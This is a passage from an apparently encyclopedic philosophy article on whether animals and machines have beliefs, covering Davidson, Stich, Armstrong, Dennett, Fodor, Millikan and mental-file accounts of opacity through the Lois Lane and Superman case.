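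This is a good reply to Davidson's conclusion, since attributing a belief roughly is still attributing it. The example of the nut is less convincing as a case of opacity. A change in what the animal wants could explain why it eats one nut and throws another, even if it thinks of nuts in the same way both times. Someone who uses a brick to hold a door open on Monday and to crack a walnut on Tuesday knows that one brick will do for both. Lois, by contrast, has information about a man under one name and fails to use it under the other. The nut would be a similar case only if the animal knew something about it as food and could not use this when treating it as a weapon.

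### The argument from holism

Davidson's second argument relies on holism, the view that a belief's content depends on the believer's other beliefs. He uses it to challenge even the claim that the dog's belief is about a tree.

1. A belief has the content it has only because of its place among many other beliefs.
2. To believe anything about a tree, a creature needs many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need soil and water, and burn.
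3. Without speech, there could not be adequate grounds for attributing enough of these beliefs.
4. So nobody is justified in saying that a creature without speech has a belief about a tree.

Davidson did not think that everyone with the concept of a tree must share a fixed list of beliefs. But he saw no reason to call a belief a belief about a tree, let alone an oak, unless the believer had many general beliefs about trees. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he likewise thought that unless the dog has many general beliefs about cats, we have no more right to say that the dog's belief is about a cat than about the surface of a cat.

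Like the argument from opacity, this one concerns what we could be justified in saying. Davidson also claimed, more strongly, that thought requires a very complex pattern of behaviour and that only speakers show such a pattern. If that were true, the dog would have no beliefs. But he presented this as his opinion, and he soon conceded that opacity and holism together suggest only that "there probably can't be much thought without language". That would still allow a dog to have a few thoughts.

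Fodor and the philosopher Ernest Lepore objected that no two people share all their beliefs about trees, so a strict holism would imply that no two people ever have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson can avoid this because he required no fixed list of beliefs. But that makes it hard for him to say how many beliefs are enough and why the dog has too few. Speech doesn't always settle what a person believes either. Danón borrows two cases from the philosopher Kathleen Wilkes. One man talks about his bones but doesn't know that bones belong to the skeletons of vertebrates. An anatomist knows this but also thinks that human bones contain a spiritual substance. Both can talk about bones at length, but we might still wonder whether "bone" quite captures what they have in mind.

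The argument makes it unlikely that the dog thinks of the oak as a tree, if that involves knowing that it is alive and needs water. But he may have a network of beliefs of his own. He may class the oak with other things that cats go up and dogs can't, and expect a cat that has gone up one to come down. English has no word for this class, which may include fences. The holist can hardly object that such a belief stands alone, because the dog's other beliefs about these things help give it its content. So holism gives us a reason to be careful about using the word "tree" to describe what the dog believes, but a much weaker reason to deny that he has beliefs.

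### The argument from the concept of belief

Davidson knew that these two arguments fell short, and put most weight on a third:

1. A creature has propositional attitudes only if it has beliefs.
2. It has beliefs only if it can be surprised to find that one of them was false.
3. To be surprised in this way, it must have the concept of belief, which is the idea of a state that can be correct or mistaken.
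4. It can have this concept only if it has language.
5. So a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

This argument is about the animals themselves. If it is sound, Malcolm's dog has no beliefs, and no evidence about how he tells trees apart could show otherwise.

Davidson illustrated the second and third premises with a coin. He believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. A loud noise could startle him even if he had no beliefs, but to be surprised about the coin he has to notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He comes to believe that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson claimed only that a believer must be able to have beliefs of this kind, not that people are always reflecting on their beliefs.

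The philosopher Donald Weiss tried to describe a creature that reflects without language. Arthur is a superdog from another planet who hatches on Earth and never meets anyone, though people watch him through one-way mirrors. One day he heats a piece of unfamiliar metal and finds that it is no easier to hammer than when it was cold. He paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agreed with Weiss that it matters whether Arthur is surprised, and that if he is, he has reflective thoughts. But he complained that Weiss's description of Arthur's movements already assumed that Arthur has such thoughts.

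Someone else can compare a fuel gauge's reading with the level in the tank, but Davidson requires a creature with beliefs to be able to compare its own states with the world. Dretske's learned functions and Millikan's consumers explain how a state can be false, but not how a creature could discover that one of its own states is false. If Davidson is right about what belief requires, a theory of false content is an incomplete account of belief, even apart from the problem of opacity that Lois's case raises.

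Davidson supported the fourth premise with an analogy to surveying. A person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance, because finding the distance requires sighting the object from two points. Davidson suggested that the idea of an objective world also depends on two points of view, belonging to two creatures that respond to the same object and communicate about it. In this analogy, language is the base line between them. Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, notes that this was Davidson's first appeal to triangulation and that he used it as an analogy. Davidson needed to show that communication is the only way to acquire the contrast between belief and truth, but he wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He added that he had no idea how else anyone could acquire it.

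### Surprise without speech

Roskies argues that no single reading of "concept of belief" makes all the premises true. Suppose that having the concept means understanding that other people can have false beliefs, which many psychologists think children manage only at around four. Then the argument demands too much of believers, since a two- or three-year-old who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has beliefs. (If infants manage it earlier, as some experiments suggest, it doesn't depend on speech.)

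On a weaker reading, having the concept of belief means only grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. This fits what Davidson wrote about surprise much better, but infants seem to grasp this before they can talk. In experiments published in 1992, the psychologist Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When the screen came down, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Monkeys and other primates also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. Roskies also considers an intermediate reading, on which having the concept means being able to attribute beliefs to others as states that help explain what they do. She finds the evidence about animals less clear here, but also finds no argument in Davidson that a believer must be able to do this. She concludes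 that the argument persuades people because they use the weak reading when they ask whether belief requires the concept, and the strong one when they ask whether the concept requires language.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers denies that surprise requires the concept of belief. On his account, surprise needs only a mechanism that detects a clash between the content that there is a coin in the pocket and the content that there isn't. The clash makes the person more alert, widens their eyes and directs their attention to the pocket. The mechanism works on what the person believes and doesn't have to represent that they believe it.

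This account also weakens part of Roskies's case. If Carruthers is right, the infants' longer looks don't show that they have even a thin concept of belief, because a simple clash detector would produce the same looks. But this doesn't help Davidson. If surprise is only the detection of a clash, a creature can be surprised without the concept of belief, and his third premise is false. If surprise involves thinking "I was wrong", he needs to show that every believer can think this, and the coin example doesn't show it. A dog could stop believing that the cat is in the oak as soon as he sees it in the maple, without ever thinking about his earlier belief.

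Couto points out that Davidson's later papers seem to drop surprise and argue directly from the concept of belief, which puts more weight on triangulation. Roskies doubts that the base line between two creatures has to be language, since acting together on an object might do as well. She also thinks that another creature could help me form the idea of an external world only if I already took that creature to be part of one. Robert Lurz adds that the arguments from opacity and holism show at most that people are not *justified* in attributing beliefs to animals that lack language. People attribute them anyway, so an animal might also attribute beliefs to another animal, with or without justification, and compare them with its own. Montminy, in *Triangulation, Objectivity and the Ambiguity Problem*, argues that Davidson's reasons show at best that a thinker must be able to triangulate, not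 that it must ever have done so.

Roger Fellows tried to improve the argument by offering new support for the claims that believers need the concept of belief and that the concept requires interpreting others' speech, but Beisecker was not persuaded in *Some More Thoughts About Thought and Talk* (2002). Verheggen, in *Replies to Kirk Ludwig and Alexander Miller* (2020), defends triangulation against Ludwig's doubts about whether it shows that language and thought are social. The question is still open, but the burden of proof is on those who say that belief requires language.

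### Was Davidson only a sceptic?

Couto defends Davidson by attributing a more modest thesis to him. On her reading, he argued that nobody could ever confirm that animals think, and he never denied that they do. Some passages support her. In 1987 he wrote that we don't need to attribute beliefs to monkeys to explain their cries of danger, but added that he wasn't arguing that they have no beliefs.

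Couto also explains why more observation might not help. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and adults seem to correct them. But Davidson thought that correcting a creature's behaviour doesn't by itself teach it that the behaviour was incorrect. He compared toilet training a dog or a child to repairing a bathtub that overflows. Couto thinks we can't tell from a young monkey's behaviour whether it has recognized a mistake or only changed its habits.

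It is hard to believe that this was Davidson's view in 1982. His thesis in "Rational Animals" is that a creature without language cannot have a thought, and he ends by saying that only communicators have rationality. In a footnote, he recalls giving at least ten lectures titled "Why Animals Can't Think", and says that in them, as in the essay, he held that only creatures that use language can think. Couto quotes the next sentence of that footnote to support the sceptical reading.

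The modest thesis is easier to defend, but Couto sees a serious difficulty. Davidson thought that several interpretations always fit the evidence, even when the creature can talk. If this is a reason to doubt that dogs have beliefs, it seems to be a reason to doubt that people do too. She replies that language introduces norms, which let us judge whether a creature acts for reasons, but concedes that this may not fully answer the objection.

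### What survives

Glock (2000), in *Animals, thoughts and concepts*, finds the argument from the concept of belief unconvincing but thinks the other considerations help to show how far thought depends on language. He concludes that animals can have simple thoughts. Bar-On, in *Crude Meaning, Brute Thought*, calls the idea that thought can exist before language "increasingly compelling".

Davidson's arguments do set limits on what those thoughts could be. He remarked that it would be absurd to try to find out, without asking, whether someone believes there is a largest prime number. A dog can show where he thinks the cat is by going there, but it is hard to imagine what he could do to show a belief about primes, or what network of other beliefs he could have to support one. At least some beliefs probably need language, or something very like it.

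Speech is also very good evidence of opacity. When Lois says that Superman is strong and Clark Kent isn't, she reveals in one sentence what an observer might need weeks to learn from watching her. We should therefore expect opacity to be harder to detect in a dog, but that gives us no reason to think a dog can't have it.

Suppose Malcolm's dog has learned to avoid a certain scent in the garden at night, because the animal that leaves it scratches. In the afternoon he chases the neighbour's cat, which he knows by sight and which is the same animal. One day the wind changes during a chase, he smells the scent coming from the cat, and from then on he leaves the cat alone. None of Davidson's arguments rules this out, and the dog would have done something very like what Lois does when she learns that Clark is Superman.

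## The view that animals and machines have beliefs only in part

Even if a dog has beliefs, it is hard to say exactly what he believes. A dog who watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard may later dig at that spot. The obvious explanation is that he believes there is a bone in the yard and wants it. Yet he doesn't know that bones come from skeletons, and he could hardly understand what makes a patch of grass somebody's yard. He may have an ordinary belief that we can describe only loosely, or his state may have only some of the features that make a state a belief.

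### Armstrong's loose reports

David Armstrong defended the idea of a loose description in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), where he proposed that reports of what a dog believes are transparent. He considered opaque reports more fundamental because they give a belief's actual content, but thought transparent ones were useful when nobody knows that content.

Suppose a dog believes his master is at the door. Armstrong gave this belief the form R(*a*, *b*), in which all three letters stand for the dog's own concepts. Concept *a* picks out the same man as our phrase "the dog's master", though the dog may have no idea of ownership. Concept *b* picks out the same door as our words "the door". R applies to the same, or nearly the same, pairs of things as our word "at". Armstrong warned that animal psychologists might need generations of research to discover exactly what these concepts are.

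The proposal accounts well for error. If the man at the door is the mail carrier, the dog's belief is false, and we can say so without knowing how the dog thinks of doors. The proposal also implies that some opaque report is true of the dog, as some are true of Lois, even though nobody can yet state that report.

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argues that the proposal fails. One of his objections is about English. An ordinary transparent report lets names and descriptions of one individual change places. Armstrong needs predicates to change places too, because the dog's concepts of being at a door or being a bone also differ from ours. Stich shows with an example that no English belief report allows this:

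1. Jones believes that the department chairman is going to audit his class.
2. As it happens, the people who are going to audit Jones's class are exactly those who have seen a giant panda being born in a zoo.
3. So Jones believes that the department chairman has seen a giant panda being born in a zoo.

The conclusion doesn't follow, even on a loose reading. If the chairman is also the best cellist in town, there is a loose sense in which Jones believes of the best cellist in town that he will audit the class, but there is no similar sense in which Jones believes anything about pandas.

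Stich calls this objection superficial, because Armstrong could invent a verb, "believes*", that behaves as he needs. A dog believes* that there is a bone in the yard if he has a belief, in the strict and opaque sense, whose concepts apply to the same things as ours, or nearly the same. But the new verb also makes the panda inference valid, so Jones believes* that the chairman has seen a panda born. Nobody could use that report to predict what Jones will do. People report beliefs largely to explain and predict behaviour, so such a permissive verb would be much less useful.

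### What a complete list would leave out

The definition of "believes*" still assumes that some opaque report is true of the dog. Stich's more serious objection is that there may be no such report. He imagines a dog called Fido who loves bones. Fido will perform all his tricks for a bone, and he scorns table scraps and dog biscuits. But he also ignores very small bones, such as those of the middle ear, and very large ones, such as the collar bone of a blue whale. A plastic bone with the right flavouring would fool him.

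Suppose that, after years of work, psychologists have a complete list of the properties that trigger Fido's response, P₁ to Pₙ, covering shape, texture and chemistry. Fido treats a thing as a bone if and only if it has all of them. A bone that has them is lying in front of him, and he tenses with anticipation. Stich asks what Fido believes.

"There is a bone in front of me" already attributes too much to Fido, since he lacks our concept of a bone. "There is an object in front of me with properties P₁ to Pₙ" is worse, because only someone who knew geometry and organic chemistry could believe that. The research has identified what Fido's concept applies to, but it hasn't given us a sentence that says what he believes. Stich thought we lack such a sentence because we can say what a creature believes about bones only if it shares many of our other beliefs about them. Davidson's holism required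 the background beliefs to be mostly true, whereas Stich required them to be shared, so on his view a creature that merely lacks most of our beliefs is as hard to describe as one whose beliefs are false. Beck (2019), in *Can we really know what animals are thinking?*, likewise argues that our ability to describe animals' thoughts is limited in principle.

An obvious remedy is to make up a word for whatever has the listed properties. This lets us state what the animal believes, but we then can't tell whether the belief is false. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, a chapter from 1983, Stich uses "furrel" for anything that Fido can't tell from a squirrel. If Fido chases an animal of a similar species, we could say that he mistakenly believes it is a squirrel, or that he correctly believes it is a furrel. Stich found nothing in our everyday ways of talking about belief that favours either answer.

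### Two parts of belief

Stich concluded that the ordinary idea of belief joins two things, the first of which is a functional role. Beliefs come from perception and from other beliefs, and they combine with desires to produce action. For example, a man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator, gets thirsty hours later while eating potato chips, and goes to the refrigerator. It is hard to explain this without mentioning what he believes and wants, and with a few changes the same story could be about a dog. Since people and dogs are related by evolution and behave alike in many ways, Stich thought it would be remarkable if beliefs and desires explained what people do but not what dogs do.

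The other part is a content that somebody can state in a "that" clause. The two parts nearly always occur together in the people around us, so we have no reason to notice that they are separate. But Stich saw that there could be "organisms or automata" whose states play the role of beliefs but, taken together, are so unlike our beliefs that none of our sentences fits any of them. Conversely, anyone can state the content of a fuel gauge's reading, but the reading doesn't combine with desires or lead to any inferences.

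Stich saw problems whether or not we count states like Fido's as beliefs. If we do, there are beliefs that nobody can report, because nothing can follow the words "Fido believes that". He thought these beliefs would also have no truth value, since we normally call a person's belief true when the sentence that follows "believes that" is true. And if Fido's beliefs are neither true nor false, we can't call his inferences good, because a good inference is of a kind that generally leads from truths to truths.

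If the belief-like states of animals and machines aren't beliefs, then by the same reasoning a scientist of the distant future, explaining a theory unlike anything known today, would have no beliefs about it, which is absurd. Psychology also couldn't make serious use of the idea of belief, because whether a state counted as a belief would depend on how closely the creature's stock of beliefs resembled ours, and this resemblance doesn't explain anything the creature does.

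Stich decided that the question of whether animals have beliefs has no answer, and he ended with a remark adapted from his young son: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." He thought the ordinary concept of belief doesn't specify which of its features are essential, because people rarely need to apply it to things that have only some of them. He considered it fairly central to the everyday concept that a belief's content can be stated, but thought this would be one of the first features scientists dropped if they revised the concept for their own purposes.

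His own example of the future scientist suggests that one of these drawbacks does not follow. The scientist's theory is true or false even though nobody alive today can state it, so a belief can be true or false even if we cannot state its content. The same could hold for Fido. If his master has secretly moved the bone, Fido is wrong about something when he digs, although our language lacks the words for his mistake.

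If no sentence fits Fido's belief, we have no report of it in which to swap terms for the same thing. But the functional role of Lois's beliefs includes her habit of turning to Superman for rescue and ignoring Clark. We could look for a similar habit in Fido even if we never found the right words for what he believes.

### Reports that are true in one conversation and false in another

By 1983 Stich had changed his mind. In *A Content Theory of Belief*, he takes "S believes that *p*" to mean that S is in a state similar to the one that would normally underlie the speaker's own sincere assertion of *p*. How similar the state has to be, and in what respects, depends on the conversation. If somebody asks why Fido is barking at an oak, "he believes that the squirrel is up there" is true. If the conversation turns to whether Fido could tell a squirrel from a squirrel-scented machine, the same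 sentence is false. So the question about animals has an answer after all, but the answer varies with the context.

People's beliefs vary in the same way. Mrs. T once knew that President McKinley was assassinated, but she gradually loses her memory until she retains almost nothing that would connect this belief with anything else. There is no moment at which she stops believing it, and by the end it seems wrong to say that she still believes it. But suppose she thinks that her husband is receiving electric shocks, which she can stop by pressing a red button if McKinley was assassinated or a green button if he wasn't. She rushes to the red one, and it is very hard not to say that she does so because she believes he was assassinated.

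Stich used this account to deny that "believes" has separate opaque and transparent senses. A gallery visitor may call two portraits "very similar" although only one sitter wears earrings, but an expert who says the same of a painting and its forgery is applying a much stricter standard. In his view, a report is opaque when the context sets a strict standard because it matters exactly which words the believer would accept. This explains why the same report of Lois's beliefs can seem right in one conversation and wrong in another. But it doesn't explain why Lois ignores Clark when she needs rescuing, which she would do even if nobody reported her beliefs.

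Starzak and Newen (2022), in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, also treat belief as a matter of degree, but the degree depends on features of the animal itself. On their account, a state is more like a belief the less it is tied to one kind of behaviour and the more freely it combines with other information and different desires. Piping plovers, small shorebirds, pretend to have a broken wing to lure predators from their nests. A plover can learn that a particular person is harmless, but once it has classed something as a predator near its nest, it has only this one response. A single animal can also have some states that are much more like beliefs than others. Vervet monkeys, for example, have a fixed escape response for each kind of predator, but they use what they know about one another's relationships in many ways.

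This lets Starzak and Newen answer Stich by reversing the order he assumed. We can find out that an animal has beliefs, or something close to them, before we know what it believes. They add that rough reports of belief often explain behaviour well enough, and borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel. Little Davy comes home from his first day at school in tears, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks Ms. Sanchez is too strict. Her report explains the tears even if Davy doesn't know his teacher's name.

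Their measure is a good way to study the functional role of belief, but used alone it would give the wrong result for Lois. She has information about a man under one name and doesn't use it under the other, which would count as a lack of flexibility. Yet this is normal for someone who has beliefs but doesn't know that both names refer to the same man.

Curry (2023), in *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief*, divides belief in another way. He argues that everyday talk of belief concerns patterns in how a creature acts, thinks and feels, whereas some psychologists use the word for inner states that produce such patterns. An animal might have either without the other. Curry's cats meow for dinner at 7.28 when dinner is at nine. They believe, in the everyday sense, that it is dinner time, and they are wrong. He thinks researchers don't yet know whether the cats also have the inner states.

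### The coin machine that went to Panama

All these accounts compare animals with people and assume that people's beliefs have definite contents. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects this assumption. His *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) begins with a soft-drink machine built to accept U.S. quarters. When a quarter goes in, the machine enters a state Dennett calls Q. Some slugs (worthless metal discs) also put it into Q, and we call these cases mistakes. But nothing in the mechanism makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-slugs. It counts as a quarter detector because its makers and users want it to detect quarters.

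Somebody then ships the machine to Panama. Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 look different from U.S. quarters, but they have the same size, weight and metal, so standard machines can't tell them apart. If the local soft-drink company chose the machine for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, then accepting one is now correct and accepting a U.S. quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. If the machine arrived by accident, Dennett thinks its first response to a Panamanian coin means nothing, and he thinks there is no further fact in either case about what the state "really" means.

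If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, we can say that its eye mistakenly signalled a fly. We can also say that its eye correctly signalled a small dark moving patch, and that any error came later. We can always remove the error by making the content less demanding, unless we assume something about what the signal is for. Most philosophers would accept this about a vending machine, and Dennett says the same about frogs. Whether natural selection can give the frog's signal a definite purpose is a separate question.

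Dennett extends the argument to people by imagining a robot. You want to see the year 2401, so you hibernate inside a robot that has to keep you safe until then. It must find energy, avoid danger, make plans and form alliances with other robots. His opponents, who include Dretske and Fodor, hold that an artifact's states can get their meaning only from its designers' purposes (though Dretske allows that a machine might acquire meanings of its own by learning). Dennett replies that natural selection built people too, as machines for preserving their genes. If being built for a purpose leaves the robot with only borrowed meaning, he argues, the same is true of us.

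Dennett illustrates what this implies for human belief by describing people who use the word "glug" for an invisible explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have encountered is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, another gas made of carbon and hydrogen, and they call it glug. They are mistaken if "glug" means only methane, but right if it means any gas of this general kind. Nothing they have done or would do favours either reading, and Dennett concludes that "there is nothing to tell".

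Dennett infers from our being unable to tell what a thought's content is that there is no fact about it. This is a large inference, and Davidson's critics rejected a similar one about dogs. Dennett makes it because he thinks that content depends on function, and that natural selection left no record of intentions that could decide between two equally good accounts of a function. His conclusion is therefore only as strong as the claim that only function fixes content. Fodor disputed that claim, and tried to explain error by how the causes of a thought depend on one another.

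Dennett also finds opacity in biological functions. Alexander Rosenberg, a philosopher of biology, had objected that an enzyme which "corrects errors" in a cell doesn't recognize them as errors, so we can describe them in any other way and the report stays true. Dennett agreed about the enzyme, but pointed out that it exists because the things it removed were errors, and other descriptions of them don't explain why selection favoured it. The explanation that mammals risk heart failure because they have hearts is opaque in the same way. In the enzyme's case, the opacity belongs to the explanation of how it evolved, and doesn't require the enzyme to represent anything in two ways.

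### Whether indeterminacy accounts for Lois

If Dennett is right, the problem of stating a belief's content exactly affects people as well as dogs, and Fido is less unusual than Stich's argument suggests. We can't decide between methane and a wider class of gases for the people in the marsh, just as we can't decide between "squirrel" and "furrel" for Fido. Starzak and Newen quote a similar observation by Beck about people's attempts to put their own simplest representations into words: "indeterminacy begins at home." So the lack of exact content is a poor reason for calling a dog's belief half a belief, unless many human beliefs are only half beliefs too.

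But Lois's beliefs about Superman and Clark aren't indeterminate in this way. The people in the marsh have one concept that fits two descriptions, and nothing they do distinguishes between the descriptions. Lois has two ways of thinking about one man, and she often acts differently depending on which she is using. If we interpreted her as having a single set of beliefs about him, we would expect her to ask the reporter at the next desk to fly, and she never does. Dennett's own method would therefore lead us to distinguish two sets of beliefs. The coin machine gives us no reason to do the same, because it goes into the same state for a quarter and a quarter-balboa and then does the same thing.

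Learning more would also have opposite effects in the two cases. Once the people in the marsh learn some chemistry, they will have to divide what they called glug into methane and other gases, or decide to use the word for all of them. When Lois learns that Superman is Clark Kent, she has to combine what she had thought of as two people into one.

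## The view that opacity comes from how beliefs are stored

Lois already has the information she has to combine. On the fourth view, she fails to combine it because she stores it in two unconnected places.

On this view, a theory of content has to specify only what a state is about and when it is true. It needn't distinguish the belief that Superman can fly from the belief that Clark can fly, since both are about the same man and are true in the same circumstances. The beliefs differ in their vehicles, the physical or computational items that carry the content, because a mind can have two vehicles for one thing. If this view is right, a theory like Dretske's or Millikan's could be a complete theory of content even if it assigns only one content where Lois seems to have two beliefs.

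### A store with two files

A very simple store of information is enough to show the idea.

1. The store has a file labelled "Superman", with the entries "can fly" and "is strong". It has another labelled "Clark Kent", with the entries "sits at the next desk" and "is not strong".
2. Somebody asks whether Superman can fly, and the store finds the answer in the Superman file. Asked whether Clark Kent can fly, it searches the Clark Kent file and finds nothing.
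3. Somebody adds the identity "Superman is Clark Kent", which links the files. A search that starts in one can now continue in the other.
4. The store merges the files into one with two labels. "Is strong" and "is not strong" now stand side by side, and one of them has to go.

| State of the store | "Can Superman fly?" | "Can Clark Kent fly?" | "Can anyone at the next desk fly?" |
|---|---|---|---|
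| Two unconnected files | Yes | No information | No information |
| Two linked files | Yes | Yes, through the link | Yes, through the link |
| One merged file | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The entry "can fly" is about the same man in either file, and it would be true in the same circumstances. The only difference is which entries in the store can be used together.

In a store like this one, information stays under its own label unless some mechanism copies it to another label for the same thing. Substitution therefore fails by default, and we need to explain why it sometimes succeeds, whereas philosophers usually start from the rule of substitution and ask why belief is an exception to it.

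The example also yields a way to look for opacity in a creature or machine without relying on anyone's reports. Call it the merging test:

1. The system has information about a thing under one label and doesn't use it under another, although it would be useful there.
2. The system learns that both labels belong to one thing.
3. It then uses the information under both labels.

The second step must supply only the identity. If someone tells Lois that Clark can fly, her new interest in him is no evidence of how she stored her old beliefs. It also helps to check that Lois extends what she believed about Superman only to Clark, and doesn't start asking the office photographer to fly as well. Dennett's coin machine fails at the first step because it has a single state for both kinds of coin. The people who talk about glug don't fit the pattern either, because what they learn makes them divide a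 concept. Someone who knows that gorse is prickly but wonders whether furze is, the case that gave Dretske trouble, does fit it.

A label need not be a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case of Kripke's in which Peter has heard of a politician called Paderewski and a pianist called Paderewski, and doesn't realize that they are the same person. Peter has two files on this person but only one name for him. The dog who knew a cat by sight and by scent would also have had two files on the cat, without having any names.

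### Symbols, files and what joins them

Fodor thought that the files contain sentences in a language of thought, often called Mentalese. In *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, Fodor (1980) claims that to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation with that content. On his view, mental processes respond only to the form of such representations, not to what they refer to or whether they are true. He illustrates this with Terry Winograd's computer program, which arranged blocks to order and answered questions about them, although the blocks existed only as entries in its memory. Fodor says that "all its beliefs are false", but this made no difference to how the program ran. Such a program should also run the same way whether two of its symbols stand for two blocks or for one. It will treat the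 symbols as separate unless something in their form marks them as belonging together.

Fodor concluded in 1980 that a thinker's thoughts can differ in content only if their representations differ in form. Explaining Lois's case also requires that representations can differ in form *without* differing in content. Aydede (1998), in *Fodor on Concepts and Frege Puzzles*, finds this idea in Fodor's later work, where a concept is a pair consisting of a referent and the mental symbol for it. Lois's concepts of Superman and Clark have the same referent but different symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor used Mentalese words as "modes of presentation", the role that Frege had given to senses.

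Aydede objects that differences in symbols may explain one person's behaviour but make general explanations mysterious. For example, people feel safer when they believe that Superman is nearby, but this generalization becomes false if "Clark Kent" replaces "Superman". If symbols explain the difference, many people must have symbols of the same type, and Aydede can't see what would make them the same type. It can't be their reference, since "Superman" and "Clark Kent" refer to the same person. The symbols probably don't match physically from brain to brain, and Fodor himself had argued that no two people's symbols play the same role in their thinking. Fodor tried to avoid the problem by treating such cases as exceptions to psychological laws that generally hold, as when Oedipus wanted not to marry his mother but tried to marry Jocasta, who was his mother.

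Aydede's objection doesn't affect the explanation of Lois herself, which requires only that her two symbols differ from *each other*. Other people who learn about Superman from the same newspapers will have roughly similar files on him. Papineau and Shea (2002), in *Ruth Millikan's On Clear and Confused Ideas*, make a similar point about the film star Cary Grant, who was born Archie Leach. His films and their publicity gave many people much the same idea of "Cary Grant", so telling someone that Jim doesn't know that Cary Grant is Archie Leach conveys a good deal about Jim. Rough similarity may be all that everyday generalizations need. Fodor defended his solution again in 2008 and applied it to Paderewski, but *When Fodor Met Frege* (2015) argues that most of this discussion is mistaken.

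One can also accept the two stores and reject the claim that content is coarse. Devitt (1990), in *On Removing Puzzles About Belief Ascription*, recommends looking at what is in the head before worrying about reports. Ralph's "belief store" has two distinct sets of mental sentences about Ortcutt. Jones, who says that Cicero was bald and Tully was not, also has two sets about the same man. Neither Ralph nor Jones is irrational, because each has two beliefs that conflict only given an identity he doesn't know. But Devitt counts the way a symbol presents its referent as part of the symbol's meaning, because it helps to explain what people do. He and Fodor could therefore agree about all of Lois's mental files but disagree about how many contents she has.

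Millikan goes furthest in the other direction. In her 2000 book, which Papineau and Shea discuss, a concept of a thing is an ability to keep track of it, and the many ways a person can recognize the thing are not part of what the concept means. A thinker can have two such concepts of the same thing where one would do, which is the fault in Lois's thinking. The opposite fault is to have one concept for two things, as when someone mistakes twins for a single person.

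Millikan also holds that a mind *treats* two representations as being about one thing when its later processing uses them together, as Lois's would if she concluded that the man at the next desk can fly. Using the same symbol twice isn't enough. Zak, a philosophy professor with amnesia after a stroke, reads his doctor's name tag every morning and says "Hello, Dr. Helm", but never remembers having met him. He presumably has the same thought each day, yet he can't use Tuesday's information about the doctor on Wednesday.

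Millikan concludes that when Lois accepts that Superman is Clark, she reorganizes her mind so that her two symbols for him become one, rather than gaining a further belief. Once she has done so, there are no separate symbols left for an identity belief to link.

Papineau and Shea doubt that this explanation is complete. Suppose someone who has long believed that Cary Grant was Archie Leach glimpses a magazine article and wonders whether Archie Leach was really Clark Gable. If the two files merged years ago, this person no longer has a separate Archie Leach file to use in wondering this. Millikan had considered such doubts in her book and argued that people who give up an identity usually have to work out afresh which information belongs where. But people often seem able to doubt an identity without doing this. Papineau and Shea suggest, among other things, that accepting an identity may usually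 fall short of full belief, so that the mind treats two symbols as the same for some purposes and keeps them apart for others. That would be more like linking two files than merging them. Despite its name, the merging test does not distinguish between the two, since either change would let the information through.

"File" has become the usual word for these stores, largely through the work of the philosopher François Recanati. On his account, what a file is about depends on how the thinker gets information into it, such as by seeing or hearing about a thing, and not on whether the information is correct. A single file on Superman could therefore contain the false entry "comes from Mars" and still be about him. Lois could also have two files on him in which every entry is true. The two problems that a theory of belief has to solve therefore have separate answers, since false content depends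 on a file's entries, while opacity depends on how many files there are and what connects them. The psychologist Josef Perner has used mental files to explain how children come to understand other people's beliefs.

### Coarse contents and loose talk

Robert Stalnaker has defended a view on which contents are even coarser. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies a belief's content with the set of possible circumstances in which the belief is true, so all necessary truths, including Fermat's Last Theorem, have the same content.

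Stalnaker looked for the missing distinctions outside content. He suggested that ignorance of a necessary truth is often ignorance of what some sentence means. That may fit Lois, who doesn't know whom the name "Clark Kent" refers to, but it doesn't help with a dog, which has no language. He also suggested that one person can have several belief states that guide behaviour in different situations and whose information is never combined. This works well for someone who knows a fact at the office and forgets it at home, but Lois can think about Superman and Clark Kent at the same time. She believes that Superman is stronger than Clark Kent, and there is no possible circumstance in which a man is stronger than himself. Dividing her beliefs into separate states doesn't help if the problem is inside a single belief. Mental files can easily account for this belief as an entry that connects her Superman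 file to her Clark Kent file.

Naive Russellians, among them Nathan Salmon, Scott Soames and David Braun, hold that "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" is true. On their view, a belief report relates a person to a proposition made up of the man himself and the property of flying, so replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" doesn't change whether the report is true. To explain how Lois can still be rational, they use John Perry's distinction between what a person believes and how she believes it. Lois believes a proposition and its negation, but in different ways, and she would be irrational only if she believed both in the *same* way. Her refusal to say "Clark Kent can fly" shows only that she rejects the proposition when she thinks of it in one particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares inferring from this that she doesn't believe it at all to inferring that Sally didn't walk to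 school from the fact that she didn't walk there naked.

Nearly everybody thinks the report about Clark is false, though, so Russellians need to explain why. Most of them say that people confuse what a sentence literally means with what it suggests. "John is sober today" suggests that John is often drunk, but it can be true even if he never drinks. Similarly, a report of what Lois believes suggests that she would accept the words after "that".

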